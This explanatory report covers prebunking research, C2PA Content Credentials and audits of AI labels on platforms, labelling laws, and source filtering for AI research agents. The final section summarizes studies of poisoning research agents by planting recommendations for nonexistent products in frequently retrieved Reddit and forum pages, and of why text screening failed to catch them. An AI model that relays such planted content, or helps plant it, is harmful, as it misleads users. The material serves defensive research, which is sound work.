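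The sizes of the effects explain part of the disagreement. Seabrooke and colleagues list 15 estimates from earlier experiments on *Bad News* of how much players' discrimination changed. Fourteen are positive, but a typical one is only about 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment with 150 people can't detect an effect that small, but Simchon and colleagues' pool of 37,000 people easily can. The increases in distrust were usually larger, often around 0.4. Some of that increase may come from taking the test twice, since in one experiment people who had not played the game also became noticeably more distrustful (0.55, against 1.40 for players). The game therefore probably makes people slightly better judges but also rather more suspicious. This conclusion is less certain for the videos, which the critics have studied less.

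The two sides also don't always measure the same ability. The video experiments asked people to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. This differs from telling false from true, since an honest charity appeal may be highly emotional and a false statistic may be presented calmly. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gordon Pennycook's group in which inoculation improved people's judgment of accuracy only when the researchers combined it with a prompt to think about accuracy.

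Other measures against misinformation have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They tested fact-checks, tips on media literacy and news coverage of misinformation. As the title indicates, people believed fewer false claims afterwards but also became more skeptical of accurate information. Stafford counts this as independent evidence against inoculation, though it is only indirect evidence, since none of these three measures was a prebunking game or video. (Platforms have funded research on both sides. Hoes and colleagues' *Author Correction* adds Meta's funding to the declaration of competing interests.)

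Extra distrust matters more because, according to Pfänder and Altay, people already err on the side of doubting true news. Seabrooke and colleagues note that most people meet far more true news than false, so a general increase in skepticism across millions of people could do more harm than good. By that standard, a campaign should have evidence that a prebunk doesn't reduce belief in true claims before buying advertising for it.

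### From social media posts to AI answers

The Instagram video taught people to notice a frightening headline, but an AI answer usually has none because the model rewrites what it finds. A chatbot that retrieved the story about yoga and cancer might report that "some sources suggest a possible link between yoga and certain cancers". The claim would be just as false, but someone trained to spot fearmongering would find none. Most of the techniques in *Bad News*, such as trolling, impersonating people and attacking opponents, would usually be missing too. Chatbots described bixonimania in the tone of a medical leaflet. Stafford mentions that researchers already doubt whether surface signs reliably identify misinformation in ordinary posts, and AI answers remove most of those signs.

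Technique training could still help the few readers who open the source, where the original wording survives.

Prebunks of particular claims should carry over better, because they don't depend on style. A voter who has read why lists of 150-year-old voters don't prove fraud can use that knowledge whether the rumor comes from a relative or a chatbot. But somebody must know the rumor in advance. Linegar and colleagues could prepare for election rumors because they return every few years in much the same form. Only the people who invented bixonimania and the hot-dog championship knew those claims were coming, so nobody else could have prebunked them. Prebunks of particular claims therefore suit familiar falsehoods that already have good refutations online, but many of the planted claims that chatbots repeat come from data voids.

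The election experiment showed that a chatbot can deliver a prebunk, and a search summary could do the same for anyone who asks how votes are counted. Such prebunks would mostly protect people against rumors they meet elsewhere, because an operator who knows enough about a rumor to write the prebunk also knows enough to keep the rumor out of its own answers. The model may also make mistakes when it writes the refutation. In the experiment, the team reduced that risk by giving the model reviewed articles and official facts to work from, but also let it draw on its general knowledge when voters asked questions.

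Some researchers want to extend prebunking to AI-written text. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) summarizes a review of 24 randomized trials with more than 33,000 participants by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. The review concludes that people are getting better at doubting AI-generated images but often find false AI-written text more credible than the truth. The measures that worked most consistently gave people information beforehand, such as short explanations of how AI systems produce text, reminders that these systems make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. These measures lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

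This is more hopeful than the results of the experiments on disclaimers, but Valenzuela and Herasimenka give no figure for belief in true information. They do acknowledge that most of the trials took place in the United States and Western Europe, and that most used fixed passages of text, although conversations with chatbots appear to be considerably more persuasive.

*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes inoculating people against the typical failures of AI rather than against particular claims. In Komissarov's courses, students work with an AI system until it fails, for instance by inventing a reference, and then practice deciding whether to accept an answer, verify it or pass the question to an expert. Komissarov argues that falling for an invented reference protects students more than being told about one. The evidence so far is informal observations from teaching,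 and the paper describes the approach as untested for AI. It also notes that, whereas ordinary prebunking teaches people to recognize propagandists' techniques, a chatbot that passes on a false claim is not trying to manipulate anyone. Resisting a chatbot's errors may therefore take longer practice than a 90-second video can give.

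## Content Credentials and the labelling of AI-made media

Prebunking and practice leave readers to judge a claim by what they can see of it, but picture, video and sound files can also carry a signed record of their origin and edits. Content Credentials are one such record, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the BBC. Camera makers use them to show that a photograph came from a camera, and AI companies use them to mark what their models generate. Social networks can turn the record into a label on a post.

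### How the signed record works

In its explanation of the standard, C2PA (2025) calls the record a manifest, which consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file, for example that a camera created it or that someone edited it. The claim ties them together, and the signature identifies who vouches for them. The standard lists 20 types of assertion and requires two in every manifest. One describes the actions performed on the file. The other contains a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. If anyone changes the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

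The signature relies on the same technology as the padlock in a web browser. The signer, such as a camera maker, has a secret key, and a certificate from an outside authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. The signer can get a time stamp from a trusted service, which proves that the file and its record existed at that moment. Without a time stamp, the record becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

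When someone edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest on export and includes the earlier version of the picture as an "ingredient". It also checks the earlier record and notes the result. Other ingredients might be a clip inside a longer video or the prompt given to an image generator. The coalition recommends signing only at significant moments, such as creation and export, because each signature takes computing effort and a long chain is harder to check.

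A validator, the program that displays the record, checks whether the manifest is well formed, whether the signature fits it, whether the certificate leads back to a trusted authority, and whether the hash matches the file. If all four checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has since altered it or the parts of the file it protects. The viewer still doesn't know whether the statements in the record are true, and C2PA does not claim to judge that. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties the statements to a particular key but does not certify what they mean.

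### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flood with a Sony camera. Under Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera signs still images, but not video, when it captures them. Sony can also verify that the subject was three-dimensional, because otherwise someone could photograph an AI image on a screen and get a genuine signature for it. If the photographer then crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the exported file has a history with two entries, one for the capture and one for the crop.

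The newspaper puts the picture on its website. Many sites deliver images through a network of servers, which often compress them again to save bandwidth. The compressed picture looks the same, but its hash no longer matches the one the photographer signed, so a validator reports that the file has changed.

A reader then posts the picture on a social network, which makes copies in several sizes. Unless the network signs a new manifest for each copy, the record is broken or gone. C2PA describes such losses as routine. Another reader takes a screenshot, which is a new file with no provenance record. For these reasons, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a manifest as evidence of origin but draws no conclusion from a missing one.

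When someone uploads a file, a platform can read the record and show a label, even if the platform's copies no longer contain the record. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind the standard, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

These losses are all accidental, but someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can also delete the record on purpose. According to the coalition's own C2PA security document, the design offers no protection against complete removal.

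### Watermarks and unsigned tags

C2PA's "durable" credentials allow software to recover lost records. The signer keeps a copy of the record, called a manifest, in an online repository and marks the picture with a watermark, an invisible pattern that contains an identifier. Software that finds the watermark can then look up the manifest. If a picture has no watermark, the software can calculate a fingerprint, a code that stays nearly the same for pictures that look alike, and search the repository for a match. A fingerprint may match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

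A watermark alone therefore provides much less information than a signed record. It is part of the picture, so it can survive a copy that drops the rest of the file, but without the repository it is only a number. A file can also contain a watermark and a signed record that contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* mentions attacks in which someone removes a manifest and attaches a new one with different statements, which could leave an AI generator's watermark in a picture whose signed record doesn't mention AI.

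The oldest and simplest signal is an unsigned tag. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for press photos, has a field called Digital Source Type where a program can note that AI generated the picture. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) calls this non-secure provenance, meaning that it is easy to edit. Anyone can remove the tag from an AI image or add one to a real photograph.

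### Two audits of platform labels

For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they correctly labeled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best at 55%. TikTok labeled only videos from its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

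In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table shows the new results and IPTC's analysis of which signals each platform seemed to recognize.

| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 | Signals recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Signed records from Google and OpenAI, but not Meta's unsigned tags |
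| Pinterest | 67% | Signed records from OpenAI and Meta's unsigned tags, but not Google's signed records |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, but not Meta's unsigned tags |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's unsigned tags |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's unsigned tags, but no signed records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably got the two top scores because each recognized the content of two companies out of three, which gives 67% if Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally. The files that each platform missed also contained the information that AI had made them, but in a format that the platform didn't read. Labelling them required reading that format, not spotting a convincing fake. Google and OpenAI use different versions of the same standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler one.

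That sort of failure is fairly easy to fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write both the signed record and the unsigned tag. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and need only the will. Meta's case supports his view. The company sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it does not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own generator.

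Even a perfect score would leave a large gap, because the audits used only mainstream tools whose makers have agreed to mark their output. Someone who uses a generator that adds no marks, or who deletes the marks, would probably avoid a label on all five platforms. Two thirds is therefore a generous estimate for images made to deceive.

The audits also counted only AI-made posts, so a platform that put an "AI" label on every photograph would have scored 100%. Testing a labeling system's accuracy also requires posting a few hundred real photographs, some cropped or brightened with ordinary software, and counting how many get the label.

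### Records on news photographs

The original idea was both to label AI images and to show that real photographs are real. News photographs are the obvious place to begin the second. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a regular crawl of news sites, which by July 1, 2026, had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, up from 0.09% in May.

The 15 are even less impressive than that figure suggests. OpenAI had signed six of them, Adobe three, the design company Canva two and IPTC four, and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. No camera maker had signed any. One record no longer matched its image, which IPTC notes typically happens when a delivery network recompresses a file. Another had an expired certificate. For images without a record, the crawl can't show whether the photographer never attached one or the news site destroyed it, and the second problem would be much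 easier to fix.

After its writer talked to every camera manufacturer, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* concluded that camera makers were waiting for news organizations to adopt Content Credentials, while news organizations were waiting for the camera makers. Samsung added the credentials to phone pictures only when the owner had edited them with AI, so ordinary photographs had none. The writer considers this backwards because it is easy to prove that a photo is genuine and very hard to prove that one is fake.

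*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* is more optimistic and calls 2025 a turning point. It comes from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led industry group that promotes the standard, and cites the group's 6,000 members, a Sony video camera that signs its footage, the start of a program to certify products, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, which brought the feature to millions of people. These advances all concern the supply of signed files. The IPTC crawl and the Indicator audits measured what reaches readers, where progress is much slower.

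Institutions that sign their own material may get more out of the standard. The British government began a trial in October 2026, which Government Communications' *Content Credentials* presents as a way to help people spot trusted government content. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, argues that if an organization signs everything it publishes, an unsigned picture in its name becomes harder to pass off as real. This works even if nobody else adopts the standard, but readers have to know to expect a signature.

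### Forged and expired records

Content Credentials that stay attached to a file can still mislead if someone gets a genuine signature for a fake. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs, and the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that allowed the camera to sign an AI image. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Early adopters thus lost the proof of origin for their real pictures. According to heise's *Photo news*, other checking sites continued to accept the fakes.

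Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found the same thing months later in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. Adobe's validator still accepted the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid, another validator rejected it, and neither indicated that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers also built a mathematical model of how the parts of the system exchange information, tested several validators and reviewed the certification program. They concluded that the standard does not achieve its own security goals.

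Some of the weaknesses help a forger. An attacker can replace the time stamp on a signed file without a validator detecting the change. Validators do not have to check whether a certificate has been revoked, so a stolen key can remain useful. The standard also lets manufacturers leave parts of a file unprotected by the hash, and the Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in an unprotected part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false location. Later in 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that credentials from the Pixel camera app, which has the program's highest security rating, can also be forged.

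Other weaknesses hurt honest users. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts twelve months expires too soon. Validators also disagree, so two people who check the same genuine picture can get opposite results.

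C2PA had already answered similar criticism in its 2025 explanation. It argues that certificates of this kind have secured websites and documents for decades, and that signers can add a later time stamp to keep a record valid after the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound, but object to how the standard combines the pieces and, above all, to what it leaves optional. C2PA recommends that signers include proof that their certificate is still valid, but a forger will not follow that recommendation. C2PA also says that its certification program allows third-party testing, whereas Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

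Privacy explains some of these choices. A validator that looks up a certificate online may reveal which picture someone is looking at, and a photographer may need to remove the location of a source's home. Golaszewski and colleagues propose other ways to protect privacy, such as extra signatures for anything that someone removes. Version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. The researchers advise against relying on the standard yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

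That advice partly conflicts with guidance from the NSA, where one of the eleven researchers works. The NSA urged organizations to start early even though the standard is immature. Each position is reasonable for some uses. A newspaper that signs its pictures loses little if the system proves flawed, but a court that accepts a signature as proof could convict the wrong person. For everyday deception, the flaws matter less than the fact that almost every genuine photograph is unsigned. Forging signatures will become worthwhile only if people learn to expect them.

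### How readers may interpret a label

When only some AI images have a label, people may assume that unlabelled images are real, even if every label is correct. Psychologists who study warnings on false headlines call this the implied truth effect.

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 images, of which 800 are real, 150 are harmless AI images from mainstream tools, and 50 are AI images made by people who want to deceive and therefore avoid marks. The platform labels two thirds of the harmless AI images, which leaves 900 images without a label. AI images make up 11% of the unlabeled images, compared with 20% of the whole feed, so a reader is right to consider an unlabeled image more likely to be real. But because the platform labeled only harmless images, deceptive ones make up 5.6% of the unlabeled images, compared with 5% of the feed, and a reader who is less careful when there is no label is slightly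 more exposed to deception than before.

The NSA and its partners warn that once Content Credentials are common, the public may distrust media without them, even though a photographer may have good reasons to leave them out. PetaPixel's writer hopes for this distrust, since an ideal system would let people distrust any picture without a record. At present that rule would be absurd, because it would have rejected all but 13 of the 6,845 news images in the IPTC crawl, and OpenAI had signed at least four of those 13.

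These are predictions, and in the closest evidence, Warren and colleagues found that labels on chatbot answers had only small effects. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, is more worried about inconsistency. According to IPTC, he told Indicator that incomplete labelling could have unexpected consequences for trust online. Someone who sees the same picture with a label on LinkedIn and without one on Instagram cannot tell which platform is right.

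People may also mistake a label about origin for a verdict on truth. "Captured with a camera" is easy to read as "this happened". Golaszewski and colleagues complain that some promotional material and public statements in favor of the standard have encouraged this confusion, although C2PA's own documents are careful about it. The NSA guidance compares the record to a nutrition label, but few shoppers read those, and people may ignore the record too.

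### Origin, truth and text

Many false pictures are real photographs with a false caption. If someone posts the flood picture three years later as evidence of a new disaster, its signature will still be valid. The record could expose the trick, because it can show when and where the photographer took the picture. But Golaszewski and colleagues managed to change both the date and the place without detection.

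AI answers are harder to label because most of them are text. Each C2PA manifest is tied to a file, but a plain text file has no place to embed one, so the signer has to store it separately. Copying a paragraph from a chat window into an email does not copy any manifest with it. The NSA guidance calls text the least tested format.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic introduced one for its models in August 2026 because of the new European rules. But a watermark is not much use to someone who has just asked a chatbot a question, because they already know that AI wrote the answer, and the watermark marks correct and false sentences alike.

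Labelling could be more useful one step earlier, during retrieval. A search tool that recognized machine-written pages could give them less weight, especially in data voids. This would disadvantage people who write true things with AI help. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, mentions non-native speakers of English and some disabled people, whose work would get the same mark as a propaganda site's. The measure would also miss false pages written without AI.

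Content Credentials are a more natural fit for pictures in AI answers. Before a chatbot shows or describes a photograph, the software could check its record and tell the reader if an image generator had signed it. Readers would then not have to open a viewer, which few would do, given how rarely they click on ordinary sources. The check would help only with the small share of images that still have a record.

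### Labeling laws in December 2026

Companies could ignore the audits because their promises were voluntary. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the results showed such commitments "cannot be taken seriously". California and the European Union now have binding rules, though some requirements have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Who must act | Duty | In force from | Covers text? |
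|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Those who use the systems to publish | Labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text | August 2, 2026 | Yes, with exceptions |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers of generative AI | Hidden disclosure and a free verification tool | August 2, 2026 (September 30 for smaller providers) | No |
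| California AI Transparency Act | Large online platforms | Detection and display of origin data | January 1, 2027 | No |
| California AI Transparency Act | Makers of cameras and recorders | Option to include origin data in what the device captures | January 1, 2028 | No |

The European dates have caused some confusion because an amending regulation postponed other parts of the AI Act. According to the law firm Cobalt, this regulation, in force since July 27, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but left the transparency duties in place. Among those duties, it eased only marking. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that generative systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. That period has just ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. Ropes & Gray puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover,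 whichever is higher.

The Act does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the code calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, the category that includes Content Credentials. Using several layers is sensible because each fails in a different way. For example, a screenshot destroys the metadata but may preserve a watermark.

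The duty to label text covers only AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility. European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that media companies can rely on their existing review procedures to qualify for the exception. A newspaper may therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it. That seems reasonable, because the editor's check protects readers better than a label would, provided the check is more than a formality.

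California's act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after the legislature had delayed it from January. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that it initially covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. On September 30, the governor signed an amendment that took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the main changes. The amendment removed the user threshold, so the act now covers small providers too. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one that is extremely difficult to remove and identifies the company, the system, and the time of creation. Anyone can check a file with a free tool, which may come from a third party.

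Because the amendment drops the visible label, the hidden one is useless to ordinary readers until somebody displays it. From January 1, 2027, under the schedule Morgan Lewis describes, platforms will have to detect origin data in uploads and show it clearly. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. It addresses the failure Indicator documented, in which platforms did not use information that was already in the file. Penalties are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, but only state authorities can sue. Repeating the Indicator audit in spring 2027 would be a good test of whether a legal duty is more effective than a promise.

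The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a ban on deleting digital watermarks. The ban should discourage companies from removing them for convenience, but it is unlikely to deter foreign fraudsters. Indicator lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the other countries with similar rules approved or about to begin.

Mandatory records also pose a risk to people who have never used AI. Masnick recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. She uses editing software with Content Credentials because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes any of that into the file, the record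 could identify her to the company she is exposing. She could strip the record first, but then her genuine footage would have no recorded history, and the company could more easily dismiss it as fake.

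## Blocking or approving sources for AI research agents

Web text rarely comes with a signed record of its origin, so an operator who wants to keep false pages out of AI answers usually has to judge pages by the site that published them. A source blocklist names the sites a system may not use, and a source allowlist names the only sites it may use. Both work before the model writes anything, so they also protect readers who never check an answer. However, they also keep out the true information on the excluded sites.

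### The same few editable pages

Research agents split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. Searching widely often fails to protect them from a single bad page, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). The Cornell Tech researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as canceling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated, meaning the public can write or edit them, and more than half of these came from Reddit. On at least 10 of the 11 topics, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group that compared products.

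Somebody who adds a sentence to such a page can therefore reach people who ask different questions. In a simulation that changed nothing on the live web, Zhang and colleagues added a recommendation for an invented product or business to one frequently retrieved page per topic. The invented product or business appeared in 38–51% of the reports for which the agent had retrieved that page, and in 22–37% of all reports. One report on Mexican food in Austin described a nonexistent restaurant as "highly recommended".

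Rates in everyday use are probably much lower. Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people often rely on community advice and manipulation can be profitable, and they ran all three agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Attacking commercial agents would have meant publishing falsehoods on the real web, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research (3 of 748). An agent can evidently write reports that cite almost no user-generated content, although it may still use pages that it doesn't cite.

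After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that people were already planting posts there to influence AI answers, and changed the forum's rules. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the resulting reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

### The measured cost of blocking

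The simplest defense is to ignore all user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues ran the 176 questions through Co-STORM twice, once as usual and once with a blocklist of eight sites: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. A language model then graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The diversity score measures how much the sources' texts differ from one another.

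| Average per report | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sources retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| User-generated sources | 2.1 | 0 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM did not search again to replace the blocked pages, so its reports drew on fewer sources. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the quality score fell by only 0.04 points and diversity by about 3%. They think that the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, regardless of what it has read, and that the diversity score misses much of what makes forum posts distinctive, such as first-person experience. They tested blocking only on Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves about six pages per question, less than half as many as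 Co-STORM, and might be affected more.

Their doubts are reasonable but don't establish that the true loss is large. None of the four criteria concerns whether a report is correct, so a report that recommends an imaginary restaurant could score as well as one that doesn't. The score also can't reflect the loss of a correct tip that appeared only on a forum. An average over eleven topics may also hide a larger loss on a few of them. If the whole loss fell on two topics of average size, the quality score on those topics would have dropped by 0.22 points. A better test would use questions with known answers, including some that only forums get right, and count the correct answers with and without the blocklist.

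The defense is complete on the eight blocked sites, since an agent can't repeat a post it never receives. The same trick can still work on other forums, wikis and review sites, and on ordinary websites that someone has broken into.

### Why screening the text failed

An operator could instead keep the forums and screen each passage for signs of manipulation. A standard filter flags wording that a language model rates as improbable, because some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used garbled text. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions on 300 genuine snippets and 300 with planted text. The planted text was more fluent than real people's posts, so the filter would have discarded the genuine snippets first. Reversing the filter to flag the more fluent text still separated the two groups poorly, scoring 0.62 to 0.68 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

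Asking a language model to judge each passage might work better. Zhang and colleagues estimated only the extra model calls this would take, 7–11% more if the model screens user-generated pages and 33–61% more if it screens everything. The lower figure seems acceptable, at least for medical questions, but it is unclear whether the judge would notice manipulation. Pradhan and Goley's models could spot impossible statistics, but a sentence praising a restaurant contains nothing impossible, so the judge would have to look up whether the restaurant exists. Training a special classifier raises other problems, since nobody has labeled examples, manipulators would adapt, and the classifier would also reject honest posts that mention a brand.

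Screening the finished report failed too. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. Their similarity averaged 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means the same content, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. That baseline is too easy to beat, because reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different ones. Still, one false sentence among 500 words would not change the whole report much, and in real use the operator has no clean version for comparison.

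### How to build an allowlist

An allowlist automatically excludes unknown sites, which a blocklist would let through, but it is hard to decide which sites to approve. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, needed an allowlist for a Japanese benchmark that tests how well language models verify claims. They approved only sites that an outside institution had already vetted, rather than judging sites themselves, and fixed the list before searching for evidence.

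| Approved sites | Vetting institution | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Government, universities, companies and other incorporated bodies with restricted web addresses | The domain registry, which issues these addresses only to verified organizations | Five address endings, such as go.jp |
| News media and related firms | Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association | 73 organizations |
| Listed companies | Tokyo Stock Exchange | 1,029 companies |
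| Sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites at least twice on politics, incidents, disasters and elections | Wikipedia's editors | 322 domains |

The resulting list has 1,397 domains. Niwa and colleagues left out blogs, including the popular platform note.com, because it is often unclear who wrote a post or who is responsible for it. They also excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might have revealed the test answers. The second exclusion makes sense for a benchmark, but a chatbot operator would presumably want the fact-checkers on the list.

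Annotators then used pages from these sites to check 1,913 claims that language models had made in reply to questions about rumors on Japanese social media. The search found at least one approved page for all but two of the claims, yet 559 claims (29%) remained undecided, which usually means that none of three annotators found evidence either way. The share was the same among claims that answered the question directly. Some of the undecided claims might be impossible to settle with any source, and Niwa and colleagues didn't repeat the exercise on the open web, so it's unclear how much of the 29% is due to the allowlist. The result suggests that a system restricted to such a list needs a good way to tell users when it has found pages but no answer.

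The list also approves whole sites rather than individual statements, so it admits everything a publicly traded company publishes about its own products. Niwa and colleagues argue that stock exchange rules constrain such statements, which is plausible for financial announcements but less so for a blog post titled "The ten best vacuum cleaners". The filter could admit the self-serving company rankings that Germain found behind many of ChatGPT's product answers, though it would block his hot-dog page.

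### Graded ratings

A rating gives each site a score rather than a yes or a no, and the operator sets the lowest acceptable score. In *CRED-1*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) published an open set of ratings for 2,672 domains on a scale from 0 to 1. They merged two older lists of dubious sites and sorted the domains into categories, with a base value of 0 for fake news, 0.3 for satire and 0.5 for sites that mix accurate and misleading reports. The category counts for at least half of the final score. The rest depends on the site's popularity, its age, the number of fact-checks about it and another rating.

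The formula gives older sites a higher score, although Loth and colleagues found that the typical site on their list is 14 years old and concluded that age is a poor sign of misinformation. Age counts for only 5% of the score, so this has little effect. Only 67 of the domains have any recorded fact-checks, and for the rest, the fact-check part of the score is based on the domain's category. The scores therefore depend mostly on the labels in the two older lists, including any mistakes in them, and are less precise than they look.

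Nearly all the sites in *CRED-1* have known problems, so Loth and colleagues warn that a missing site should count as unknown, not as reliable. By contrast, the system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026), which writes reports on the trustworthiness of news articles, kept sources that scored at least 0.7 in a different set of ratings and gave every unlisted site a score of 0. The ratings therefore act as an allowlist that excludes unrated sites along with propaganda sites.

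Alwasiak and colleagues' system found more trustworthy sources after a reranking step, but the final reports were weak. They averaged about 0.08 on the official measure of how well they answered the questions human assessors considered important, and nine of the 30 scored zero. The team submitted only one version, so the effect of the cutoff is unknown, but the result shows that choosing reputable sources is a small part of writing a useful report.

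Scores in the middle of the scale are the hardest to use. Exactly half the domains in *CRED-1* score between 0.4 and 0.6. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests AI agents on artificial websites, left out sites in that range because models in pilot tests struggled to tell them from good or bad ones. A cutoff decides these cases arbitrarily, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 would exclude all the *CRED-1* domains in between.

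Language models can also rate sources. *DREAM* (2026) has a model score every domain that a research agent cites from 1 to 10, with government agencies and leading universities at the top and social media and unverified blogs at the bottom. This covers sites that no human has rated, but an agent loses points for citing a forum even when the post is right.

A blocklist of the worst-rated sites would remove far fewer sources than a ban on all user-generated content. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about 100 claims, most of them from fact-checkers' files, and checked the cited sites against Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. On average, low-rated sites made up 2.3% of the rated sources for GPT-4o, 2.0% for GPT-5, 1.1% for Qwen Chat and 0.7% for Perplexity. But 14–15% of the ChatGPT conversations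 contained at least one disinformation site. A short blocklist might therefore have improved about one in seven ChatGPT conversations while removing about one in fifty of their rated sources.

Newer models may have less need for lists of blocked or approved sources. Without a list, 0.4% of GPT-5's sources were low-rated when it reasoned at length before answering, compared with 2.2% when it didn't. However, Vykopal and colleagues excluded unrated sites, so these figures leave out any bad sites that nobody has rated yet.

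### Controls in current products

The main AI providers let customers filter sources themselves. The table summarizes their documentation in late 2026.

| Product | Who sets the filter | Approved sites only | Blocked sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | Developers | Up to 100 domains | Up to 100 domains |
| ChatGPT deep research | Users | Yes, or a preference for chosen sites | Not described |
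| Claude web search | Developers and administrators | Yes | Yes, but not in the same request as approved sites |
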